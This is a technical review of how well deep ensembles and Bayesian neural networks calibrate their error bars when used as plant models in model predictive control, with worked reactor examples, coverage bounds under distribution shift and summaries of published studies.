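# Calibration of neural ensemble and Bayesian uncertainty when a predictive controller moves the plant

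## Predictive control with a learned model and the meaning of calibration

Model predictive control (MPC) controls a physical process, called the plant, by repeated optimisation. At each sampling instant, a computer reads the plant's state, uses a model to predict how the plant would respond to different sequences of future inputs, and selects the sequence that best meets the control objective within the operating limits. It applies only the first input, then repeats the calculation at the next measurement. Industry has used MPC since the 1980s (Wu, Christofides and colleagues, 2024, *A tutorial review of machine learning-based model predictive control methods*), mostly with models that engineers derive from mass and energy balances. Neural networks trained on plant data increasingly replace those models.

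A network of this kind makes errors, and the controller needs an estimate of their size. Deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks are two common ways to get one. In a deep ensemble, engineers train several networks separately on the same task and treat the disagreement between their predictions as uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and therefore over its predictions. Both methods give each prediction an error bar. Calibration is the agreement between those error bars and the errors that actually occur. Engineers usually check it on recorded data, but once the controller runs, the inputs it applies determine which states the plant visits, and the recorded data may hardly cover those states.

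### A reactor with a temperature limit

*Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) models a continuous stirred-tank reactor based on a real process incident. Reactants flow through the vessel while a cooling system removes the heat of reaction. The desired reaction releases hydrogen. The temperature must stay below 480 K because the rate of a side reaction between sodium and the solvent becomes significant there, releasing more hydrogen and a great deal of heat.

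An energy balance shows why the limit is so strict:

dT/dt = (q/V)(T_in − T) + (heat released by reaction)/(ρC_p) − UA(T − T_c)/(ρC_pV)

Here q is the flow through the volume V, T_in the temperature of the feed, T_c that of the coolant, ρC_p the heat capacity per unit volume, and UA the rate at which heat crosses the wall per degree of temperature difference. The cooling term grows linearly with T. The reaction term contains a factor exp(−E/RT), where E is the activation energy and R the gas constant, so it rises far more steeply. Above some temperature the coolant can no longer remove heat as fast as the reaction releases it, and the reactor heats itself faster and faster, which chemical engineers call thermal runaway.

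Let x(k) be the state at step k (the concentrations and the temperature) and u(k) the cooling input. MPC with a horizon of N steps then solves this problem at every step:

- minimise the summed cost of the predicted states and the inputs over the next N steps,
- with x̂(k) = x(k), the measured state, as the starting point,
- with x̂(i+1) = f(x̂(i), u(i)) as the prediction model,
- with every input inside its allowed range and every predicted temperature below 480 K.

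In the published reactor, the horizon is two steps. The temperature may rise at most 5 K above the operating point, so the plant runs at about 475 K, close to the limit by design.

A neural network can supply the function f. Wu and colleagues note that deriving balance equations for a complex nonlinear plant is tedious and costly, whereas a network can be trained on records of x(k), u(k) and the resulting x(k+1). *Embedding Linear Equality Constraints in Probabilistic Neural Networks for Dynamic Modelling* (2026) does this for a jacketed batch reactor with two consecutive exothermic reactions. The network predicts the next state from three concentrations, the temperature and the jacket temperature. It replaces four coupled differential equations, but its design still enforces the mass balance exactly. To predict more than one step ahead, the controller feeds each predicted state back into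 the network as the next starting point.

A model never matches the real plant exactly. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write the general problem as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where w is an unpredictable disturbance and f is wholly or partly unknown. The types of model they survey express error differently. Linear regression gives bounds on its coefficients. A Gaussian process, a statistical model defined by how strongly it correlates nearby points, returns a variance with each prediction. A plain neural network returns only the prediction, so its error estimate must come from either a worst-case bound on how fast the function can change or an approximate Bayesian treatment.

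### Why the controller needs error bars

Suppose the network predicts 478 K for the next step and its error is roughly Gaussian. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 K, the 480 K limit is four standard deviations away and the chance of crossing it is about 3 in 100,000. If the standard deviation is 3 K, the chance is about 25%. The right cooling input therefore differs between the two cases, even though the point prediction is the same.

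MPC measures the temperature at every step and so corrects its own mistakes, but only after they have happened, which can be too late near a runaway. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports that imposing limits on the mean prediction alone did not keep batch processes safe. The model often extrapolated in uncertain regions, and large violations recurred in later batches, even though the training data by then contained examples of the actions that had caused them.

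Engineers divide the uncertainty in a prediction into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the process or the measurements, such as sensor noise or fluctuations in the feed. More data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, for instance because the records contain few hours above 476 K. More data from there would reduce it, and so might a better model structure, as Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*. The usual model adds the two as variances:

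σ²_total = σ²_aleatoric + σ²_epistemic

If noise dominates the uncertainty about the reactor, the operator has to leave a permanent margin for it, but if ignorance dominates, a few careful hours near the limit could shrink the error bar. Ignorance also varies more with the plant's operating state, since it depends on where the data are.

### What calibration means for a continuous prediction

For a yes-or-no event, calibration is easy to state: of all the events given a probability of 0.8, about 80% should happen. Temperature is continuous, so the definition has to go through quantiles. Let F be the cumulative distribution that the model predicts for the next temperature, and let F⁻¹(p) be its p-quantile, the value below which the model places probability p. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, count a model as calibrated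 if

P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Y is the outcome and the probability runs over inputs as well as outcomes. The measured temperature should come in below the predicted 95% quantile 95% of the time, below the median half of the time, and so on. A statement about intervals follows directly. The stretch between the 2.5% and the 97.5% quantile should contain 95% of the outcomes.

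Coverage is the fraction of outcomes that fall inside the model's prediction intervals. Coverage below the nominal level means that the model is overconfident, and coverage well above it means that the intervals are too wide. Coverage is easy to compute, but it is also easy to raise by widening the intervals, so the predictions must also be sharp. Kuleshov and colleagues measure sharpness as the average variance of the predicted distributions. A model that always predicted the reactor's long-run temperature histogram, regardless of the current state, would be perfectly calibrated on data from that long run but useless for control, because its prediction would be the same for every cooling input.

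A reliability curve shows calibration at all levels at once. For each of the chosen levels p₁ to p_m, it plots the fraction p̂_j of outcomes that fall below the predicted p_j-quantile against p_j. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. If the model's error bars are too narrow, the curve lies above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high ones. For example, if only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the 95% quantile, the point at 0.95 has a height of 0.80. The sum of the squared gaps (p_j − p̂_j)² summarizes the curve in one number.

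The negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores each prediction separately. For a Gaussian prediction with mean ŷ and standard deviation σ it is

NLL = (y − ŷ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²),

averaged over the data. The first term punishes error bars that are too small for the error, and the second punishes error bars that are large. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero puts the minimum where σ² equals the mean squared error, so training on this score pushes the error bars towards the right size. The penalty is lopsided. With a true error of 3 K (root mean square) and the constant left out, the score is 1.6 for a stated σ of 3 K, 2.25 for 9 K and 4.5 for 1 K. Being too confident by a factor of three costs much more than being too cautious by the same factor, which suits a plant with a hard limit. But the NLL mixes accuracy with calibration, and its value in isolation tells one very little. It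 serves to compare models on the same data.

The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) compares variances with squared errors directly. The definition for regression in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) sorts the predictions into bins of equal width by their stated variance. In the common simplified form,

UCE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |mean squared error in bin b − mean predicted variance in bin b|,

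with n_b of the n predictions in bin b. Suppose 90% of the reactor predictions state a variance of 1 K² and have a mean squared error of 1 K², while the other 10% state 4 K² and have a mean squared error of 16 K². The UCE is then 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 K². The weights n_b/n deserve attention. If the plant later spent 60% of its time in the conditions of the second bin, the same model with the same errors would score 7.2 K².

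Wibbeke and colleagues computed a range of these measures on real, synthetic and deliberately miscalibrated data, and found that several gave contradictory results for the same correction of the same model. They judged two to be the most dependable: a variant of the UCE that divides each bin's gap by the stated uncertainty, and a measure that combines coverage with interval width. Because the measures can disagree, an author who reports one favourable score may have picked the measure that gave it.

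### Error bars of the right size and error bars in the right order

An error bar can be useful in two ways. It can have the right size, so that a stated 3 K corresponds to errors of about 3 K. It can also rank the predictions correctly, with larger bars where the errors are larger, even if the sizes are wrong. Neither property implies the other. If every stated standard deviation is a third of the true one, the ranking is perfect but the bars are far too small. A model that attaches 2 K to every prediction when the errors average 2 K gets the overall size right but doesn't rank the predictions at all.

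Casado-Pérez, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *Better Calibrated, Better Planned*, found both failures in one study. They simulated a fleet of small autonomous vessels mapping an oil spill. A learned model reconstructs the spill from scattered measurements, and a planner sends the vessels where the model is uncertain. They measured size by the UCE, and ranking by how far a curve of error against uncertainty, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, lies from the diagonal.

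| Model, at the end of the missions | UCE (×10⁻³), lower is better | Deviation of the ranking curve, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 15.9–71.5 | 0.031–0.067 |
| Gaussian process | 1.9–7.2 | 0.089–0.161 |

The ranges cover five planners. The ensemble's error bars were largest roughly where its errors were largest, but they were far from the right size. The Gaussian process's error bars were about the right size on average, but they were not larger where its errors were larger.

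Whether the size or the ranking of the error bars matters more depends on the use. The planners in that study rescaled the uncertainty map before using it, so only the ranking could influence where the vessels went. With a temperature limit of 480 K, the size matters because the controller has to keep a margin in kelvin. For the earlier prediction of 478 K, a stated standard deviation of 1 K implies a 2% risk of crossing the limit. If the true standard deviation is 3 K, the risk is 25%, however well the error bars rank the states. Wrong sizes are easier to correct than a wrong ranking, because a single multiplier can fix error bars that are all too small by the same factor but can't fix their order.

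### Calibrated under which distribution?

The quantile definition involves a probability, so it requires a distribution. Kuleshov and colleagues draw input-outcome pairs independently from one fixed distribution, and their guarantee of calibration holds for further draws from it. Theory for learned models in MPC often assumes a single distribution too. For example, Wu and colleagues' bound on the prediction error assumes, among other things, that the training, validation and test samples all come from the same distribution.

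*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves for discrete outcomes that a calibrated model gives the correct average of any function of the outcome, including the objective that a planner tries to minimise. In a test on supermarket inventory, where MPC decided the daily orders, recalibrating the demand model cut the combined total of spoiled goods and unmet demand from 20,506 units to 16,793. But demand in that test came from historical sales, so the controller's orders could not change it. In a reactor, the cooling input at one step helps determine the state from which the network predicts at the next.

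Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, therefore defines calibration relative to μ, the joint distribution of histories and forecasts that arises while a particular controller runs. That controller may be a baseline, an earlier version or the one under assessment, and evidence gathered under one μ need not carry over when the frequencies of operating conditions change. In the study on oil spills, the deep ensemble had a UCE of 8.1 × 10⁻³ and the Gaussian process 11.3 × 10⁻³ on test spills observed along random paths, as in training. At the end of the planned missions the order was reversed, with the ensemble worse under every planner and the Gaussian process better. The missions also ended with more measurements than the offline tests, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of where the vessels sampled. It does show that a description of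 the ensemble's calibration is incomplete without the test conditions.

Average coverage can also hide a great deal within a single distribution. Wibbeke and colleagues warn that good coverage over a whole dataset does not imply good coverage at each point. The reactor makes the danger concrete. Divide its operating range into region A, the ordinary conditions, and region B, the last few kelvin below the limit. The recorded data come from cautious operation: 95% of the points lie in A and 5% in B. The network's nominal 95% intervals have a coverage of 0.97 in A, where data are plentiful, and 0.57 in B, where they are scarce and the reaction rate climbs steeply. Over the whole test set the coverage is

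0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.57 = 0.95,

exactly as it should be. Now install an MPC controller that runs hot because hot operation pays, so that the plant spends 60% of its time in B. Neither the network nor its errors at any given state have changed, yet the coverage becomes

0.40 × 0.97 + 0.60 × 0.57 = 0.73.

| | Predictions in A | Misses in A | Predictions in B | Misses in B | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
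| Recorded test data | 9,500 | 285 | 500 | 215 | 0.95 |
| Closed-loop operation | 4,000 | 120 | 6,000 | 2,580 | 0.73 |

The miss rate rises from one prediction in twenty to more than one in four, and nearly all the misses occur next to the limit. A test on the 500 points in B would have detected this immediately, but no test that averages over the recorded data could have.

The 60% is an invented figure, and a rather harsh one. A deployed network generally moves the states away from those it was trained on. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) derives an approximate size for this effect, but the size varies from plant to plant. *Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation* (2026) measured it for a drone that moves a ball along a beam. In closed-loop trials, about 15% of the points with a constant target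 and 18% with a moving task lay further from the training data than a set threshold, compared with 1.0% in the validation data and 2.6% in the test data. If region B took up 18% of the reactor's time, coverage would be about 0.90, and the failure rate would still be twice the nominal one.

### How far coverage can fall

Coverage can fall between the test data and closed-loop operation by at most the total variation distance between their two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) established a bound of this kind for conformal prediction, a method that sets the width of intervals from the errors on held-out data. Correia and Louizos give a short proof in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025).

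Let c(x) be the probability that the interval at reactor state x contains the outcome. Let P be the distribution of states in the test data and Q the distribution in operation. The loss of coverage is the sum over all states of c(x) · (P(x) − Q(x)). This sum is at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which it reaches when c(x) is 1 wherever P exceeds Q and 0 everywhere else. If the errors at a given state change too, the same argument works with the joint distribution of states and outcomes.

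In the example, the two distributions differ most on the event that the plant is in region B, which has probability 0.05 in the data and 0.60 in operation (assuming that the mix of states inside each region stays the same). The distance is therefore 0.55, and the bound guarantees coverage of at least 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40. The true coverage is 0.73. The bound is loose because it uses no information about the errors, so it has to hold even if the intervals always succeed in A and always fail in B. In the example, coverage in the two regions differs by only 0.40. For two regions, the exact loss of coverage is the shift in probability times this difference, 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22.

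A tighter bound must use the errors themselves. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the error distributions, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. This distance is often much smaller. In the reactor it is at least 0.22, because the two cumulative distributions differ by that much at the edge of the interval, and it can reach 0.55 only if some error size separates A from B completely. Computing it requires errors measured in closed-loop operation, which are unavailable until the controller has run. Total variation is also hard to obtain because, as Correia and Louizos remark, estimating it is impractical without the densities of both distributions.

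Because the bound is loose, it is hard to build directly into a controller. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, study a vehicle among pedestrians and assume, as in the reactor example, that the deployed controller changes how often each state occurs but not the distribution of errors at a given state. To keep a 95% guarantee under a shift of at most δ, one can use the (0.95 + δ)-quantile of the recorded errors instead of the 0.95-quantile. A shift of 0.02 requires the 97% quantile, which is usable, but a shift of 0.55 would require a 150% quantile, which does not exist. Wang and colleagues therefore split the state space into small regions and apply the correction inside each one, where the shift is small. In the reactor, separate intervals for A and B, each with a coverage of 0.95, would keep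 that coverage however the controller divided its time between them. But the interval for B would rest on a twentieth of the data, all recorded when the plant passed through B only occasionally.

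## How deep ensembles estimate uncertainty and when their members agree wrongly

Separate intervals for each operating region work only where the records contain enough data from that region. Elsewhere the controller has to rely on the model's own error bars, which usually come from a deep ensemble. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes deep ensembles as the de facto standard because they outperformed approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks, but adds that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

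### The method step by step

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks.

1. Give the network two outputs for each predicted quantity, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), where x stands for the current state and input.
2. Make M copies of the network, each with its own random initial weights. The paper recommends M = 5.
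3. Train each copy separately on the whole dataset, shuffled differently each time, by minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL).
4. At each prediction, run all M copies and combine their outputs.

Minimising the NLL trains each network to predict the right variance, which minimising squared error alone does not. "Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" showed that, on a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, the spread of networks trained on squared error gave worse error bars than networks trained on the NLL. It also reported that results got worse when each network was trained on a random resample of the data, which contains about 63% of the distinct points on average.

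The combined mean and variance are

μ\* = (1/M) Σ μ_m

σ\*² = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ\*)²

Engineers read the first term of the variance, the average noise that the members predict, as aleatoric uncertainty. They read the second term, the spread of the members' means, as epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble predicts a mixture of M Gaussians. The method replaces it with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance, which makes quantiles easy to compute.

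Both interpretations are approximate. The variance output includes whatever error remains during training, even error from a poor fit, so it can be large when the process has no noise. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that the spread involves no explicit comparison of x with the training inputs. The spread rises in unfamiliar conditions only if the members' predictions happen to differ there, which engineers have to test.

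### Five members and one wrong answer

In a hypothetical reactor that runs at about 350 K, five ensemble members predict the next temperature as 350.0, 350.4, 349.8, 350.3 and 350.0 K. Their mean is 350.1 K. The squared deviations add up to 0.24 K², so the spread is √(0.24/5) = 0.22 K. The reactor actually reaches 356 K, so the error is 5.9 K, 27 times the spread.

Including the predicted noise helps little. If every member predicts a noise standard deviation of 0.5 K, the total standard deviation is √(0.25 + 0.048) = 0.55 K, and the error is still almost eleven standard deviations. With a limit at 353 K, the controller would calculate that the limit is more than five standard deviations away and make the move, and the reactor would exceed the limit by 3 K.

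A simple identity shows which part of the error the spread can capture:

average squared error of the members = squared error of their mean + squared spread

In the example this is 34.858 = 34.810 + 0.048. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), which uses an ensemble to detect when a robot's surroundings differ from its training simulations, relies on the variance being exactly the part of the error that comes from disagreement. A large spread therefore guarantees that at least some members are far off, but a small spread doesn't guarantee that any are accurate, because the rest of the error is common to all members. Here that common part is 99.9% of the total, and it can't be calculated from the five predictions.

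### Why members extrapolate alike

The ensemble members share their data, architecture and training objective. They also share an inductive bias, which is the tendency of an architecture and its training to favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. They differ only in their initial weights and the order in which they saw the data.

Many networks are built from piecewise linear units, and beyond the last training points their output soon becomes a straight line. The data near the edge fix the slope of that line, so it is nearly the same for all members. If the slopes differ by a standard deviation δ, the spread at a distance d beyond the data is about δd. But the reaction rate rises exponentially with temperature, so the real response curves away from all the lines. A missing curvature c produces a shared error of about cd²/2, which grows faster with distance than the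 spread does. With δ = 0.022 and c = 0.118 per kelvin, the spread at 10 K beyond the data is 0.22 K and the error is 5.9 K, as in the example. The error is 13 times the spread at 5 K and 27 times at 10 K.

Shared errors also occur inside the range of the data. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained ten networks on 85 simulated crashes and tested them on five others. The networks predicted how far a steel bumper beam deforms when it hits a barrier, given the thickness of its two parts. Nine members had test errors between 2.45% and 2.50%, while the tenth trained badly and had an error of 6.69%. Bands of two standard deviations either side of the mean should have contained about 95% of the simulated displacements, but they contained 42% on average. In the worst crash they contained only 5%, because the nine good members made nearly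 the same predictions and shared the same bias.

In three of the five test crashes, the bad member widened the band from a few millimetres to 10 or 11 mm and raised coverage to between 65% and 67%, so most of the ensemble's coverage came from a training failure. Those three crashes had a part slightly thicker than 2.6 mm, the stated upper end of the sampled range. The two crashes with coverage of 5% and 6% were well inside the range. The test covered only one point on the beam in five crashes, and the networks had no variance output, so the bands reflect the spread alone. But the simulations had no measurement noise for a variance output to represent, and a user who treated the spread as the whole uncertainty would have been badly misled.

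Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found similar agreement in networks that pass information between neighbouring points of a graph. One task was to fill in traffic speeds on a road network from a limited number of sensors. A five-member ensemble predicted the speeds better than a constant guess, with a typical error of 13.6 against 16.4. But its NLL was worse, at 2.39, compared with 1.37 for the constant guess with a constant error bar and 0.98 for a Gaussian process. The ensemble's error bars were small almost everywhere, and some of the largest were at the sensors.

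To find out how similar the members were, the authors averaged their weights into a single network. It generally performed worse than one member, so the members had not converged to the same weights. They had different weights but computed nearly the same function. The authors call this epistemic collapse, and they prove a limit on disagreement that helps to explain it. Consider how far one member deviates from the ensemble mean. At the training points the deviation is close to zero, because every member fits the data there. If the members are smooth, the deviation cannot grow quickly in between. For exact fits, the total variance between members is at most

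(ρ − E_min)/λ

Here ρ bounds the expected roughness of the members' predictions, measured by squared differences between neighbouring points. E_min is the least roughness a function can have while fitting the data, and λ is small when some points have only weak connections to the training points.

Graph networks are smooth by design because each layer combines the values of neighbouring nodes. In the paper's illustration, the predictions of ordinary feed-forward networks diverged freely between training points. Most plant models are of this ordinary kind, so the collapse in spread may not be as large for them. But anything that makes all the members smooth still limits their spread, whether or not the plant is smooth.

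### What more members change

Five members give a rough estimate of the spread. If their predictions follow a Gaussian distribution, the estimated variance has a relative standard deviation of √(2/4), or about 70%, and dividing by the number of members M instead of M − 1 makes the estimate 20% too small on average. Adding members reduces this randomness, but the estimate converges to the variation between training runs, which does not include the error all members share.

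For years engineers took the number of ensemble members from earlier papers without testing it. Yang and Yee (2023) tested it in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*. They used 9,800 simulated flow conditions and predicted six aerodynamic coefficients of a missile with ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 networks. They then looked for the scaling factor for the ensemble's standard deviation that minimised the NLL on validation data. A factor below 1 means the error bars were too wide.

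| Members | Fitted factor, average of six outputs | Factor expected with independent errors, 1/√(2M − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.771 | 0.577 |
| 4 | 0.345 | 0.378 |
| 8 | 0.186 | 0.258 |
| 16 | 0.135 | 0.180 |

The paper's results and proof show a growing overestimation of uncertainty, although its abstract calls this trend an underestimation. With 16 members, the error bars were about seven times too wide.

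The proof compares squared error with predicted variance, which are equal on average if each member is calibrated. Averaging the members reduces the squared error by the squared spread, and the variance formula adds the squared spread to the predicted variance. The gap between error and variance therefore always shifts towards caution by twice the squared spread, which makes an ensemble of calibrated members underconfident.

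The last column of the table follows from the same argument. Suppose each member is calibrated with variance v and the members' errors are independent. The mean of M members then has a squared error of v/M, while the formula predicts a variance of v(2 − 1/M). The correct factor is the square root of the squared error divided by the predicted variance, which is 1/√(2M − 1). The measured factors roughly follow this curve, but independence cannot be the whole explanation, because Yang and Yee also report that accuracy hardly improved as they added members.

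*Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) also found that ensembles' error bars were too wide, this time in dynamics models, which predict the next state as a plant model does. The paper used four recorded datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and measured how far the observed quantiles deviated from a uniform distribution, where 0 is perfect. On held-out data, the ensembles scored between 0.19 and 0.23, single networks of the same kind between 0.12 and 0.15, and single networks that predict the state variables one after another between 0.06 and 0.13. Most outcomes lay close to the ensemble's predicted median, as happens when error bars are too wide. The paper gives the same reason as Yang and Yee, that each member's variance was already about right and the spread between members'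 predictions added to it.

A shared error reconciles these results with Chavare's, which they seem to contradict. Let b be the error common to all members, so that the mean has a squared error of b² + v/M. On data like the training data, the variance outputs have learned to cover b, so adding the members' spread makes the error bars too wide. Chavare's networks had no variance output to cover b. When a plant moves away from the training data, b can grow beyond what the variance outputs were trained on, and the error bars become too narrow.

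A correction that is right for the recorded data can make a predictive controller more confident where its model is already wrong. Yang and Yee multiplied the error bars by the fitted factor. For two members, this reduced the average gap between nominal and observed coverage on test data from 0.076 to 0.034, after less than a minute of computing. Suppose fitting to validation data for the five-member reactor model gave the theoretical factor for five members, 1/3. The total standard deviation at the unfamiliar state would shrink from 0.55 K to 0.18 K, and the error of 5.9 K would become 32 standard deviations instead of eleven.

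### Larger networks, smaller disagreement

Making the networks larger can also reduce their disagreement. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, began with ten groups of networks, averaged the predictions within each group, and measured the disagreement between the group averages. This disagreement must shrink as the groups grow, because every average approaches the same function. With 64 independent networks in a group, the standard deviation between averages is an eighth of that between single networks. Kirsch demonstrated the effect on a sine curve with only four noisy training points, so the networks did not disagree less because they had learned more from data.

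Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network behaves like such a group because its layers average over many units. In image classifiers for handwritten digits, disagreement between networks fell as they became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Ranking images by disagreement still separated digits from pictures of clothing, and did so slightly better in the wider networks. Splitting large networks into sub-models recovered some of the lost disagreement, which fits the hypothesis, though Kirsch allows for other explanations.

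There are also theoretical reasons to doubt ensembles of large networks. A common argument for ensembles is that their variance is proportional to that of a Gaussian process, which grows with distance from the data. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) examines this argument for random-feature models, simplified networks in which only the last layer learns. The proportionality follows if the random features are assumed to be Gaussian. Without that assumption, the ensemble variance of models with more features than data points no longer matches the usual notion of uncertainty. Many plant models are modest in size (Yang and Yee's networks had seven layers of 128 units), so the collapse may be milder there than in image models. An engineer who enlarges a plant model should still check the spread again, because the old and new values are not comparable.

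### How well the spread ranks errors

Ensembles seem to do better when judged on whether they identify where the errors are largest. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several measures of uncertainty on simulated robots. In offline model-based reinforcement learning, a model learns from recorded data and a control policy then trains inside the model, without access to the real system. This resembles MPC with a learned model, since both use an optimiser that searches for inputs the model scores well and can exploit the model's errors.

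The study tested the measures in two ways. First, it applied each model to data collected by other policies. Second, it trained policies inside the model with no penalty for uncertainty, selected the five whose predicted performance most exceeded their real performance, and replayed their predicted steps in the true simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the actual error, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no correlation. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner.

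| Measure | Other policies' data, HalfCheetah / Hopper | Policies that exploit the model, HalfCheetah / Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation (noise and spread) | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.58 / 0.75 |
| Largest noise predicted by any member | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.58 / 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 / 0.36 | 0.04 / 0.50 |
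| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 / 0.11 | −0.02 / 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation had the highest rank correlation throughout, although two simpler measures came close. Predicted noise did almost as well as disagreement even though the simulators are deterministic, which confirms that the variance output reflects model error. On HalfCheetah, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.61 on states selected by an optimiser, which is a warning for control. No number of members was best in every case studied.

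It also found that the ensemble can be very certain far from the recorded data. The researchers measured the distance from each predicted state and action to the nearest recorded one, then tested how well the ensemble standard deviation identified the top 10% of distances and the top 10% of errors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.79 for distances and 0.90 for errors. High certainty far from the data can therefore be justified, since the model sometimes generalises correctly there. Along the predicted trajectories, the errors came in spikes instead of growing steadily with distance.

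The rarest and largest errors matter most for a plant with a hard limit, and the ranking was less useful for detecting them than its high score implies. For the worst 1% of errors, the score was 0.93 but the average precision was only 0.25, so about three out of four alarms would have been false, averaged over possible alarm thresholds.

The researchers then used the ensemble standard deviation to penalize uncertain predictions, and also lengthened the predicted trajectories. With one setting for all tasks, average performance was 43% higher than with an earlier method that used the largest predicted noise and separate settings for each task. Benechehab and colleagues later challenged the preference for ensembles. On three of their four Hopper datasets, policies trained with a single sequential model outperformed those trained with an ensemble, although there were only three runs each and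 results varied widely between runs. The two results are compatible because adjusting the penalty's weight can compensate for error bars of the wrong size, much like rescaling the uncertainty maps in the oil-spill study.

### Making members disagree away from the data

If the members agree because of what they share, one remedy is to make them share less. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) identifies preserving functional diversity as the main difficulty of deep ensembles. Random initial weights and shuffling provide enough diversity in some problems but not in others. The paper points to anchored ensembles as one answer, in which each member receives its own random draw of weights from a prior distribution and training penalises movement away from that draw. The members agree where there are enough data to outweigh the penalty, but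 where there are none, each member's predictions depend more on its own draw.

Randomised prior functions apply the same idea to the predictions. Member m predicts

f_m(x) + β p_m(x)

where p_m is a random network whose weights stay fixed, β sets its scale, and only f_m learns. On the training data, f_m learns to cancel p_m. Away from the data nothing forces it to, so the different p_m drive the members apart. In the reactor example, prior functions that vary by 6 K between members could produce a spread of several kelvin at the unfamiliar state, enough to cover the error of 5.9 K.

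However, the engineer chose the 6 K. Far from the data, the spread reflects β more than the reactor, and a prior scale of 1 K would have left the controller overconfident. The cancellation can also extend beyond the data if f_m has learned the general shape of p_m instead of only its values at the training points. Any spread that remains on the data adds to the excess caution that Yang and Yee found, which is why they warn against making the members too diverse.

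Giving the members different data is a cruder method. Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-CHEM*, built an ensemble of 15 control policies for a robot arm that handles laboratory vials. They trained each policy on its own random quarter of the 4,000 demonstrations, which increases diversity but gives each member far less data. When the spread stays above a threshold set from successful runs, a rule-based controller takes over. For this to work, the spread must be larger in dangerous situations but need not be calibrated. Jones and colleagues present the link between spread and danger as a hypothesis.

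Training can also reward disagreement directly. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* trains ensemble members to agree on the training environments and disagree elsewhere. The paper still does not treat low variance as proof that an environment is familiar. Unless training covers the full range of possible conditions, the members may agree by coincidence in regions they have never seen.

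## How Bayesian neural networks estimate uncertainty and what approximation loses

A deep ensemble uses a handful of the networks that fit the recorded data. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) in principle uses all of them and weights each by its plausibility given the data, so its error bars would not depend on which few networks training produced. The exact calculation is intractable for a network of useful size, so engineers approximate it. Some approximations give smaller error bars than the exact calculation would in states that the recorded data don't cover. Other errors would remain even if the calculation were exact.

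### The posterior and the predictive integral

Let w stand for all the weights of the network and D for the recorded pairs (x_i, y_i), where x_i contains the state and the input and y_i the next state. The engineer first chooses a prior p(w), usually an independent Gaussian around zero for each weight. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution of the weights once the data are known:

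p(w | D) = p(w) · Π p(y_i | x_i, w) / p(D)

Each factor p(y_i | x_i, w) is the probability of the measured outcome if the network had the weights w. With Gaussian noise it falls as the squared error grows. To predict at a new x, the method averages the predictions of all possible networks:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

As in an ensemble, the variance of this average consists of the mean noise and the spread of the predictions across networks.

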